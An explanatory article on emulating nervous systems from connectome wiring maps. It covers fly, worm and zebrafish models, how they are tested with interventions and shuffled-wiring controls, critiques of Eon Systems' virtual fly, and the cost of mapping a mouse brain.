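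To test predictions in living flies, the researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. One added protein makes a neuron fire under red light, and another silences it under green light. In their largest experiment, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, 4 caused some extension, so it was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. However, only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

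The model also unexpectedly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress MN9, although earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to weak salt. It predicted a weaker effect than that of bitter-sensing neurons, which could block even the response to strong sugar. Both predictions held in live flies. Activating either group stopped flies from extending the proboscis to weak sugar, but only the bitter neurons stopped them at a sugar concentration 20 times as high.

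The researchers then studied a separate circuit, which makes the fly groom its antennae when sensors on them detect touch or vibration. Two groups of these sensors connect directly to the same intermediate neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Judging by the counts alone, both should excite it. In the model, only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. The second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect in the model, which may explain the difference. Silencing these three neurons in the model removed the inhibition, but the researchers did not test this in flies.

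91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test were consistent with experiments. Without the 106-type experiment, where most of the correct answers were "no", the share was 84%. The predictions covered feeding and antennal grooming, and the tests mostly concerned whether a neuron matters, not how fast it fires. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. Троицкий вариант, a Russian science newspaper, warns that press reports have repeated the 91% as if it measured how faithfully the model copies a fly.

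Making each synapse 30% stronger or weaker lowered accuracy only to 88% or 85%. Some results depended more on whether synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of false alarms in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

### Where the assumptions fail

Some of the wrong predictions have clear causes. Activating a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so activating it probably frees the feeding circuit from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene in Usnea that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced. This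 suggests that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

Minnick and colleagues kept the same constants but used BANC, the map that covers both a fly's brain and its nerve cord. They set pass criteria for 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven passed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses. The escape response failed. The giant fibre, the neuron that triggers a sudden take-off, makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for the jump, and in the model its spikes had no effect on them. In real flies, electrical synapses also connect these cells. The pathway worked once the researchers manually added a connection on each side, equivalent to at least 104 synapses.

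The simulation of smell failed more broadly. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which encode odours for learning. In the BANC model, each of two test odours activated 68% of them, largely the same ones. Asis (2026) had the same problem with the FlyWire map in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*. In both models, the problem came from excitatory neurons in the fly's first smell centre. In the animal, these neurons act partly through electrical synapses. Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of these neurons' synapses to 15%. Asis reversed the sign of 44 neurons and then multiplied the strength of a later set of connections by eight. The two corrections are incompatible, but both made the odours distinguishable, so success at telling odours apart cannot show which correction, if either, resembles the fly.

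### Training what nobody measured

Another way to find missing values is to start from the circuit's known function. Part of the fly's visual system detects motion, so a correct model of it should detect motion too. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network called flyvis from the wiring of 64 cell types. They used backpropagation, the procedure that trains language models, to find values that let the network estimate motion in film clips.

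The wiring repeats across the eye, so the researchers copied one local pattern over 721 columns, each of which processes one point in the visual field. This gave 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Many neurons in this part of the fly do not spike, so each model neuron has a smoothly varying voltage V:

τ × dV/dt = −V + V_rest + inputs from other neurons + light

Light acts directly only on the photoreceptors. Each connection contributes α × sign × N × f(V_sender), where α is the strength of one synapse, N is the number of synapses, and f leaves positive voltages unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The researchers took N from the connectome and the signs mostly from data on which transmitters the cells make. They did not know α.

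To keep the number of unknowns small, the researchers assumed that all cells of a type share the same properties. They counted CT1, a very large neuron, as two types because its two ends work almost separately. With 65 types, the model has 734 unknowns: 65 resting voltages, 65 time constants (τ), and a strength per synapse (α) for each of the 604 pairs of types that connect. Within one pair of types, ten synapses are exactly twice as strong as five, but ten synapses between a different pair may be stronger or weaker. The researchers also calculated how much each assumption simplifies the problem.

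| Assumption added at each step | Values to find |
|---|---|
| None, so any neuron may connect to any other | about 2.2 billion |
| The wiring repeats across the eye, and cells of a type share properties | about 3 million |
| Connections reach at most five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types found in the connectome connect | about 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to synapse count within each pair of types | 734 |

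The training clips came from the animated film *Sintel*, for which a computer had calculated the true motion at every point in every frame. A second, ordinary network, called the decoder, converted the activity of flyvis into an estimate of that motion. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports that the decoder has 7,427 trained values, ten times as many as flyvis. The decoder receives only the activity at one instant, so it cannot compare past and present images, and flyvis has to do that instead.

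Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions without using any recordings of neural activity, then compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cell responds more strongly to light or to darkness, and the typical prediction across the versions was right for all 32. The models also reproduced the best-known result in the field, that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, with four subtypes of each for four directions of motion. The models did make errors. For example, in the version the researchers examined most closely, the cell type Tm4 responded to light with the wrong sign.

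The two successes have different causes. Networks with the real wiring but random values for everything else also predicted the preference for light or darkness well, so that result depended little on training. They predicted direction poorly. Trained networks given only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, also predicted activity poorly. Predicting direction required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

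Even with both, training did not always lead to the same answer. The fly's T4c cells prefer upward motion, but in the 50 versions of the model, some T4c cells preferred upward motion, some preferred downward, and some had no preference. The average errors of these three groups on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), a model that always answers "no motion" scores 5.77, so all three groups had learned something, but the upward group beat the downward one by only 0.019. Lappalainen and colleagues found that versions with lower errors tended to have more realistic tuning. But Karaneen and colleagues (2026), whom Dhawan cites, retrained sets of flyvis models and found that similar task performance does not reliably identify the models whose tuning matches experiments.

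One recording from a real fly would show which direction of motion T4c prefers. It would also help identify how other cells respond, because the versions of the model with the correct T4c preference also had the correct responses in two of the cell types that feed into it, Mi4 and Mi9. The versions in which T4c preferred downward motion had these two responses reversed.

This method depends on knowing what a circuit does and on having few values left to fit. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the second condition on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, retrained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. Without any measurements of connection strength, the typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. With even noisy measurements, it stayed above 0.9 at every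 density. Brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging, but the method also requires a known task, and nobody can name a single task that the whole brain of a fly or a person performs.

Researchers can also train a connectome on tasks that the animal never faces. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with the male fly's wiring and one learned strength for each connection. Among other things, the network learned to match simple English descriptions to events. Its wiring comes from the fly, but its connection strengths come from training on this task. According to the paper, doing well at a task does not show that the biological arrangement of the connections matters.

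### Measuring more

The most direct solution is to replace guesses with measurements, but more detailed neuron models need more measurements. Unlike a point neuron, a compartment model can include how a signal weakens as it travels from a distant branch to the cell body. To build one, the modeller needs to know how many ion channels of each kind are in each segment of the cell. With five segments and four kinds of channel, that is 20 values per neuron, or 2.8 million for a fly brain if every neuron has its own values, excluding synapses.

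Detailed models are also slow, which makes them harder to fit because fitting means running them many times with different values. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, report that a detailed model of one area of rat cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to produce ten minutes of activity, or nearly 29 processor-hours for each simulated second. The whole-brain fly model of Shiu and colleagues needs about five minutes on one processor thread.

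Recordings of activity can narrow down the unknown values, but no method has captured single spikes in more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active, now reaches nearly all the neurons of a larval zebrafish and about a million in a mouse's cortex. Voltage imaging can distinguish single spikes but covers only tens of thousands of neurons.

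Recordings from the scanned animal itself are the most useful but very rare, partly because experimenters have to find each recorded cell again in the images. In MICrONS, the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, researchers have both wiring and activity for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*. That is about a tenth of the neurons in the sample.

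Passive recordings also leave it unclear which neurons drive which. If two neurons tend to fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by stimulating one neuron and watching the other. Doing this for every pair would mean measuring about 91,000 effects in the worm and 19 billion in the fly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to guide estimates of these effects. Its analysis of the wiring suggests that fly brain activity is divided among small groups of neurons, with little influence between groups. If this holds in living flies, experimenters could study one group at a time. Modellers may not need to record every neuron either. Theoretical work that Dhawan cites found that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine much of what the wiring does not.

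### Why most models cannot learn

In both fly models described above, the voltages change during a run but the connection strengths do not. Since a scan records only one moment, fixing the strengths is the simplest choice. Letting them change would also make a model harder to test, because after an hour of simulated experience a modeller could no longer compare it with the original map.

Modellers leave out neuromodulation for a similar reason. The connectome does not show which cells neuromodulators affect. Shiu and colleagues treated dopamine and serotonin neurons as ordinary excitatory neurons that act within milliseconds, although their effects in the animal often last much longer. Hunger, for example, acts mainly on the fly's sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. The model has no variable for hunger, so the experimenter has to imitate it by changing the input.

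A frozen model can still react to taste, combine signals, and briefly hold information as activity circulating in a loop. It could also contain old memories, if the animal stored them in synaptic strengths and the scan captured them. But it cannot turn a new experience into a lasting memory. If an experimenter punished the Shiu model after each of a thousand tastes of sugar and then let the activity die down, the next taste would have the same effect as the first. A frozen emulation of a person would likewise forget each conversation once the activity that carried it faded.

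### Adding a learning rule by hand

Asis (2026) shows what it takes to unfreeze even one kind of synapse. When a real fly smells an odour and receives a shock, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to output neurons that promote approach, so the odour becomes less attractive. Asis made 18,674 connections of this type changeable in the Shiu model and left all the others fixed. After each punished trial, the program reduced a connection's strength by

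η × e × d × w₀

where e is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, w₀ is the original strength and η is 0.000005. If the Kenyon cell fires 50 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times, the connection loses 2.5% of its original strength per trial. A second term restores 1% of the accumulated loss after each trial.

After 30 trials, the approach neurons' response to the punished odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while their responses to two other odours changed little. The model could then learn a second odour while keeping most of what it had learned about the first. The effect disappeared when Asis made the rule use the activity of the wrong Kenyon cells, so it depended on the right cells being active.

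But Asis supplied most of what made the model learn. The connectome has no sensors for pain, so Asis delivered the punishment by making 12 dopamine neurons fire. Asis also chose the learning rate, the recovery rate, and the corrections to the smell circuit. Over a 30-trial pause the synapses kept 74% of their weakening, which follows from the chosen recovery rate (0.99^30). Asis says this number is a check on the code and does not measure a property of the brain. Reward learning did not work because sugar activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward.

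Minnick and colleagues found that a model can also appear to learn for the wrong reason. They added a similar rule to the BANC model, and after training, none of 20 simulated flies approached the punished odour. But none of the flies that received only the punishment approached it either. Most of the Kenyon cells in this model kept firing even without an odour, so punishment still weakened their synapses. After the researchers reduced the faulty connections in the smell centre, only flies that had experienced the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour.

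### Fast signalling and slow change

Over milliseconds to seconds, a neuron's behaviour depends mostly on ions flowing through channels in its membrane. Physiologists have had good equations for this since Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the squid's giant axon in 1952. The integrate-and-fire equation is a much simplified version. Modellers lack the values these equations need for each cell, but they know how to measure many of them, at least in a few cells at a time.

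Researchers often do not know which equation describes how synapses change during learning. Different molecular processes control changes that last seconds and changes that last hours or longer, and sleep, hormones and drugs also affect them. To work out the equation, researchers would want to follow many identified synapses in a living brain while recording everything that reaches them, but the methods that resolve every synapse kill the animal. They can study synapses in a dish or in a small part of a living brain, and have found equations that describe those experiments well. Nobody knows how far these equations hold during ordinary life.

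Even in the fly's smell circuit, which biologists have studied closely, details of the learning rule are easy to get wrong. Dopamine weakens the synapse if it arrives with or just after an odour, but strengthens it if it arrives before. Minnick and colleagues used a rule that weakens a synapse only if the receiving neuron also spikes, although in real flies the weakening happens even when experimenters block those spikes. When they removed this condition, the simulated flies still learned to avoid the odour, and still did so only when it was paired with punishment, so it was impossible to tell from their behaviour which rule the model was using.

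A longer test can sometimes distinguish two learning rules that look the same at first. Asis connected the model to a simulated body and compared a rule that only weakens synapses with one that also takes timing into account. After one block of punishment, the simulated fly slowed from 2.14 to about 0.2 millimetres a second as it approached the odour with either rule. Asis then reversed the order of odour and dopamine to undo the training. With the timing rule, the fly returned to nearly its original speed in all four cycles of training and reversal. With the weakening rule, it recovered to 0.95 millimetres a second the first time and never exceeded 0.32 after that. A copied brain with a slightly wrong learning rule could likewise pass every test on its first day and later diverge from the original.

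## How well do copied nervous systems behave like the animal?

No model built from a connectome behaves like a whole animal yet. The best ones reproduce a few behaviours or reflexes, such as a worm's winding path towards food or a fly's response to sugar. In the most widely seen demonstration, a virtual fly walks, grooms and eats, but most of the movement comes from software that engineers wrote or trained separately. The way a copy moves is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it is.

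### What to test

Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard tests among the field's main problems. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interventions, as well as predictions of neural activity. The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, adds that an emulation needs to be scored differently from an AI system such as a navigation program, which only has to get through a maze, because an emulation succeeds only if its internal activity corresponds to the animal's.

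Researchers can test a model of a nervous system by fitting it to some recordings of the animal's neurons and checking whether it predicts the rest. They need to hold some recordings back because a model with thousands of adjustable values can match almost any recording they fit it to. A model can still make correct predictions through the wrong mechanisms, so researchers should also silence or activate the same neuron in the model and in the animal, and compare the results. They can also test the model in situations that weren't used to build it, and check whether experience changes it as it would change the animal.

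Researchers also need a control, so they scramble the connectome, usually by giving each neuron new partners while keeping its number of connections, and leave everything else the same. If the scrambled network does just as well, the result does not depend on the animal's wiring.

The Carboncopies Foundation asks for a model whose neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's. Taken literally, this standard is too strict. Sandberg and Bostrom's is fairer because it allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

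### The worm

Researchers in Cambridge published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Forty years later, no program does everything the worm does, even though the worm has only 302 neurons.

The worm's wiring diagram has the same gaps as other connectomes, and the integrate-and-fire equation does not suit an animal in which few neurons seem to spike. Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite measurements in living worms showing that the anatomy alone poorly predicted how activity spreads between neurons. Having so few neurons may even make the worm harder to model, because most types include only a few cells, too few to average out a mistake about one of them.

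OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. It has produced a simulated body and software for running the connectome with neuron models of varying detail. In its best-known animations, the body swims through a fluid, but the programmers supply the wave of muscle contractions directly. Getting realistic neuron models to generate that wave has proved much harder.

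Bossard and colleagues describe BAAIWorm (2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as a biophysically detailed model of one sensorimotor circuit in a closed loop with a body and its surroundings, meaning that the model's movements change what it senses next. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, divided into compartments, and a soft body with 96 muscles. Its developers took the neurons' shapes and connections from anatomy but had electrical recordings from only a few cell types. They adjusted the connection strengths until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together about as much as in recordings from living worms, and they also fitted the link from motor neurons to muscles.

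The virtual worm in BAAIWorm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. When the developers altered the network's structure, its activity and the worm's movement both changed, which is evidence that the structure matters in the model. However, the developers had fitted the model to the recordings it matches, and part of the zigzag comes from the fitted link between the network and the muscles. The model does not simulate egg-laying, mating or learning.

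In their September 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues still credited worm models with reproducing only specific behaviours. They mentioned proposals to activate neurons with light and measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. These measurements would replace many of the values that modellers now fit.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean off virtual dust, and eating. Millions of people saw the claim.

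Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the team had built the fly by combining existing parts: the brain model of Shiu and colleagues, the flyvis model of the visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few neurons, turns that activity into commands, and runs the body for 15 milliseconds.

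| In the video | What the brain model supplies | What engineers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity of the neuron type oDN1, which sets the speed | A controller, trained to imitate real flies, that moves the legs |
| Turning | Activity of DNa01 and DNa02 | The same controller, and the amount of turn for a given activity |
| Grooming | A response to dust in neurons that trigger grooming | The movements of the front legs |
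| Feeding | A response to sugar in the motor neuron MN9 | The movement that follows |

The brain model therefore helps to select the behaviour, and the controllers carry it out. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands from the brain into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has none of these neurons, and it uses the output of only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Eon says it chose the mappings between neurons and movements by hand, and that the visual activity is somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour.

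Preserving Hope argues that engineers could replace the connectome with a script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and get much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation similarly argues that a body that can already walk can turn even badly timed signals into convincing steps. These critics are right about the video, but the connectome may still contribute. Nobody wrote the route from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 by hand, and in the brain model alone, sugar almost never activates MN9 after the connection strengths are shuffled. The same shuffle would probably stop Eon's fly from eating, but it could not show that the wiring coordinates the fly's legs, because the wiring does not do that.

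Eon has not published such a control. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that the code for the brain model was public but the code connecting it to the body was not. Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen") reported that there was still no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who helped develop flyvis, says it is therefore unclear whether Eon's model is more accurate than a random network.

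The same article says Eon connected the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. The company's own account instead describes mappings chosen by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. In either case, the ability to walk does not come from the connectome.

### Where the 91% comes from

Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, wrote that Eon's uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues reported that figure in 2024 for their brain model's predictions about feeding and grooming circuits. Their model had no body, so the figure does not measure how accurately Eon's virtual fly behaves.

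Троицкий вариант also traces a 95% figure to Eon's announcements and notes that it does not appear in the 2024 paper. The figure may be the model's score in the experiment on 106 cell types.

Andregg acknowledged that the FlyWire map does not include the body, so the team could not trace the real motor neurons to the muscles, and that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories. He has also argued that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard the Shiu model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Philip Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

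Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that defined a minimal brain emulation. That definition requires a model to represent the diversity of cell types, but the Shiu model gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Eon's fly therefore seems to fall short of the minimum, even apart from its missing nerve cord.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington answered Eon with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They kept the worm network's internal values fixed and trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. After training, the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring could not have contained instructions for walking.

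The experiment proves that a biologically meaningless model can produce realistic walking. Eon connected brain and body differently, so the result doesn't prove that its fly is meaningless. The team suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but did not try one. In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer asked for this control and for a shuffled worm connectome. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. That reviewer also asked how the team could have recognised a useless model if it had not known from the start that the model was useless. A shuffled control would have helped, because it can show whether the wiring contributes anything even when the model looks plausible.

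### An untrained fly connectome in a body

Minnick and colleagues used no training. In October 2026 they put their BANC model, which includes the nerve cord, into the NeuroMechFly body. The activity of the leg motor neurons sets the size of each leg's steps, but the body's own controller still produces the stepping rhythm. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour, many of them behind walls.

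The flies with intact wiring found an average of 30.25 of the 32 odour sources, compared with 5.8 for flies with shuffled wiring and 2.2 for a random walk. The researchers also recorded the intact flies' leg commands and replayed them with the senses disconnected and a slightly different starting direction. The flies reached 2% of the sources this way, compared with 94% when they started in that new direction and could sense the odour.

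These results seem to show that the fly's wiring can navigate. But a hand-written rule does the steering. It compares the odour on the two sides of the head directly, without using the network, and shortens the steps on the side where the odour is stronger, so that the fly turns that way. The network supplies one number, v, which measures how strongly the output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours, favour approach over avoidance. If v is positive and the odour differs by at least about 1% between the sides, the rule multiplies the steps on the stronger side by

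1 − 0.8 × v, but never by less than 0.3

In the intact network v averages 1.41, so the formula gives a negative number and the rule uses 0.3 instead. The steps on that side shrink to 30% of their normal size, and the fly turns sharply towards the odour. In the shuffled network v averages 0.11, so the steps shrink only to 91% and the fly barely turns. Shuffling therefore ruins navigation by reducing v, whether or not the wiring contains a circuit for finding food.

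Minnick and colleagues tested this themselves in a smaller arena with three sources. Flies with shuffled wiring found an average of 0.1 sources, but 2.55 when the researchers held v at 1.44. Flies without a working mushroom body found none, but all three when v was held at that value. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, reached the same conclusion a month later by rebuilding the system from the published description.

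| Condition in the rebuilt model | Sources found, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Intact wiring | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 |
| Intact wiring, odour rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Random walk | 1.9 |
| Intact wiring, v fixed at 1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, v fixed at 1 | 22.9 |

The rebuilt fly with intact wiring found fewer sources than the original and missed the target that Muñoz Arias had set for a faithful copy, so the exact scores may not apply to the original model. The comparison between conditions is still persuasive, particularly because it agrees with the original team's test.

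The team behind the October study also switched off all the steering rules, including the odour rule, and activated single types of neuron that carry commands from the brain. Activating DNa01 on the left turned the simulated fly 116 degrees to the left, and activating it on the right turned the fly 150 degrees to the right. Living flies turn in the same directions. DNa02 should also turn the fly towards the active side, but activating it on either side had no clear effect. DNp09 makes living flies walk forwards but slowed the simulated one. The wiring therefore carries some of the right commands, but not reliably.

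### What the wiring does without a steering rule

Muñoz Arias also ran two complete connectomes, the female BANC and the male map published in September 2026, and labelled every engineered addition. Sugar on the mouthparts made both simulated flies extend the proboscis. Both also resisted a push on a leg joint. This reflex reduced the joint's movement by 27% with the male wiring and 12% with the female wiring, and it usually persisted when Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with motors or springs.

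Neither fly could walk on six legs without an added controller. They moved only one or two legs at a time and tipped over. In simulated flight, the body tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second.

Muñoz Arias also shuffled the wiring in several ways. Sugar no longer drove MN9 when the shuffle ignored cell types, but it still did when neurons exchanged partners only within a type. The response nearly disappeared when each neuron kept its partners but the synapse counts moved between them. This response therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, rather than on exactly which individual cells connect. A single kind of shuffle would not have shown this. However, Muñoz Arias used only five shuffled networks of each kind. In a comparison of six networks, the real one would rank highest or lowest by chance one time in three, so results that recur across several tests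 are stronger.

The two connectomes also gave different results. An object rushing towards the fly produced a take-off signal with the male wiring but never with the female wiring. Part of the visual system is poorly labelled in the female map, so the result may not reflect a difference between the sexes, or even between the two animals. A model built from one map may reproduce that map's gaps, and only a comparison with living flies can show which model is right.

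### Training the fly's wiring to walk

Another way to coordinate six legs is to train the network until it walks. Jin, Zhu and colleagues did this with a network called FlyGM in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (February 2026). Its connections and their synapse counts come from the FlyWire map and stay fixed. Training sets each neuron's properties, the rule for updating the neurons' activity, and the networks that connect the neurons to the senses and joints. FlyGM first learned to imitate an existing walking controller and then improved by trial and error.

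It learned to start walking, walk straight and turn, and it learned to fly after separate training. The researchers gave several other networks the same walking training and measured how far each one's body angle strayed from the target.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning fast at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring (FlyGM) | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Fly wiring, shuffled | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Standard artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |
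| Random wiring | 12.1° | 125.4° |

The fly's wiring made walking more accurate, especially in fast turns, and FlyGM also learned faster. But the shuffled network learned to walk straight too, so seeing a simulated fly walk would not show that its controller had the right wiring. The advantage also does not depend on reproducing the fly's signals correctly. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, although Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory, and a version of FlyGM without synapse counts or signs still beat the other networks.

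FlyGM also has to coordinate the legs without the nerve cord, because the FlyWire map ends at the neck. In a living fly, the brain and nerve cord do this together. Jin and colleagues present FlyGM as a way both to design better controllers and to study the fly, but the comparison supports the first use more strongly. They did not test whether silencing a particular neuron has the same effect in FlyGM as in a living fly.

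### Predicting a fish's brain activity

ZAPBench, which researchers at Google, Harvard and Janelia released in 2025, tests only predictions of neural activity, not movement. They recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of one larval zebrafish for two hours, under nine conditions that included moving patterns, flashes and darkness. A model receives a stretch of past activity and predicts roughly the next 30 seconds for every neuron. The researchers score it on parts of the recording kept out of training, including one entire condition.

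The first models did better than simple baselines, such as predicting each neuron's average activity, but could still be improved. A model given the three-dimensional video of the brain did better than models given only each neuron's activity trace. This suggests that turning the video into traces discards useful information.

These models learned patterns in the recording without using the fish's wiring map, which was unfinished, so none of them is a copy of the fish. The recording has about one measurement a second, which is too slow to show whether a model predicts individual spikes correctly. Some unknown share of the fish's activity probably cannot be predicted from its past at this resolution, so even a perfect emulation would not get a perfect score.

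The benchmark will be more informative about emulation once researchers finish mapping the synapses of the same fish. They can then give one model the real wiring and another a shuffled version, and compare the models' predictions. If the real wiring does not help, either it adds little beyond what the recordings already show, or the models do not yet use it well.

### Which tests the models have passed

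| Model | Unseen activity | Interventions | New situations | Learning | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | No, fitted to recordings | No comparison with living worms | One behaviour | No | Partly, changes to the network alter its movement |
| Eon's fly | Nothing published | Nothing published with the body | Nothing published | Cannot learn | Nothing published |
| Minnick and colleagues | Failed on odours until adjusted | 7 of 15 pathways | Yes, but with a hand-written steering rule | Odour avoidance only, after the same adjustment | Yes, but navigation depends on one number |
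| Muñoz Arias | No | Some reflexes and commands | Could not navigate by smell | Cannot learn | Yes, for feeding and the leg reflex |
| FlyGM | No | No | Mainly the tasks it trained on | Only during training | Yes, more accurate than shuffled wiring |
| ZAPBench models | Yes, better than simple baselines | No | One condition held back | No | Used no wiring |

No model has passed all five tests, and the passes come from different models. The table also leaves out the Carboncopies Foundation's requirement that an upload carry the memories of the individual whose brain it came from. Researchers could test this in a fly by teaching it to avoid an odour before they scan its brain. If the scan and the model preserved the memory, the copy should avoid that odour without further training, and a copy of an untrained fly should not.

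## How far away are a mouse and a human emulation?

An emulation needs a scan of the brain, a model of how its neurons respond and learn, and a computer that can run the model. Computers are nearly powerful enough to emulate a mouse brain and, at reduced speed, a human brain. Scanning a mouse brain is mainly a problem of money and labour, and a human brain is 2,400 times larger. The model is the hardest part to forecast, because nobody yet knows which measurements it needs. Forecasts for a human emulation therefore range from the 2040s to the next century.

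### What a mouse scan would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of producing a complete mouse connectome with electron microscopes. According to Schons, it expected imaging to cost $200–300 million, proofreading to cost $7–21 billion, and the whole project to take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024) broke an adapted version of the estimate into $300 million for five years of imaging, $400 million a year for two years of aligning and tracing, and about $2 billion a year for proofreading. At that rate, $21 billion would pay for roughly ten years of proofreading, making 17 years in total if the steps ran one after another. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives Wellcome's projection as about 15 years and $10 billion.

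Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that manually proofreading a mouse connectome would take about 100,000 person-years. That is nearly three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, far less than the 40 hours a difficult cortical neuron takes. The low average is plausible because about 52 million of the neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small and have few branches.

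Schons now thinks researchers could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, E11's protein barcodes, and Google's PATHFINDER software. Proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the older estimate, so most of the saving has to come from PATHFINDER and the barcodes.

At PATHFINDER's reported speed, proofreading the mouse brain's 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of human work, 740 people would need five years. At $10 an hour, their wages would total $74 million, most of Schons's budget. Barcodes might reduce the work further, but nobody has yet used them across a whole brain.

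Cheaper proofreading alone would not bring the total down to $100 million, because imaging, aligning and tracing cost $1.1 billion in E11's breakdown. Expansion microscopy could lower the imaging cost because it uses cheaper microscopes. The fast ExA-SPIM costs $175,000 to $250,000, although its resolution is still too coarse. Reaching $100 million therefore depends on several new methods working together on a scale that nobody has tried. Later in the same essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems more realistic, and later ones in the tens of millions.

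Work on this scale has started slowly. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme. Schons says the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected one of its largest projects, led by Harvard, but the technical work appears to be continuing without the agency's support.

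### From a mouse to a human

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a human brain at about 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. A useful unit for comparing whole-brain scans is the microscope-year, the work one microscope does in a year of running day and night.

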